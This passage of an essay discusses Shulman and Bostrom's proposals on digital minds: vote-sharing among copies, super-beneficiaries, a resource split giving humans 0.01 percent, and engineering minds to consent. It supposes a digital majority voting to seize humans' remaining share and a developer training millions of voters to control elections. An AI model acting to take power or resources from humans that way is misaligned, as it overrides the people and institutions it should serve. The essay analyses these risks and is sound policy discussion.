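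Sharing a vote works best when a person makes copies of themselves. A thousand copies would each have a thousandth of a vote, so making them would bring no political advantage. But after thirty years, one copy may be a doctor and another a composer, with different opinions, and each would still have a thousandth of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. The rule seems fair on the day of copying, when the copies are plausibly the same person, and less fair every year after that. It is also unclear how the rule would apply when a company makes the copies, since a company has no vote to share.

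*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of proposals by Bostrom and Shulman, drew a broader objection. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls it too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it tries to adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world where their basic categories may no longer apply. Copying lends some support to this objection. "One person, one vote" requires officials to count persons, and it's hard to say how many voters there are when an instance can run for ten minutes, split into fifty and leave its notes to a successor. The objection doesn't supply an alternative, though, and a government would still need some rule for deciding whose interests count.

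Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does, and they list fast reproduction as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this seems to confuse individuals with groups. A thousand hungry strangers together have a stronger claim to a food store than one hungry person, but none of them needs food more than that person does. Someone who thinks morality compares individuals one at a time could therefore accept a billion digital minds without agreeing that any of them outweighs a human. This distinction helps less with the political question than with the moral one, because elections add up votes.

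### A compromise, and who would uphold it

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do extremely well. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to digital super-beneficiaries, and giving the digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. The last option is almost as good for total well-being as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds might make the world enormously richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times today's entire economy.

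The hard part is making the agreement last, because humans would be outnumbered and slower, and the digital majority could vote to take the remaining 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors.

This means designing minds to consent. Many people would object if parents similarly engineered their children's genes to make them obedient, even if the children grew up happy. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences, though they don't claim these settle the matter. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but a developer has to choose some preferences for a digital mind, so it might as well choose ones with good results. An engineered child might also have suppressed desires that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas a developer might be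 able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

A developer that can reliably make 100 million digital citizens respect human property could also make them support its own candidate. Each would legally have a vote, but the developer would control the result, much as if it had voted 100 million times. Requiring copies to share one vote would not prevent this, because the developer could retrain each copy slightly and argue that they are all different people. To protect an election, a government would have to limit how many voters any one developer may train, however much those voters differ from one another.
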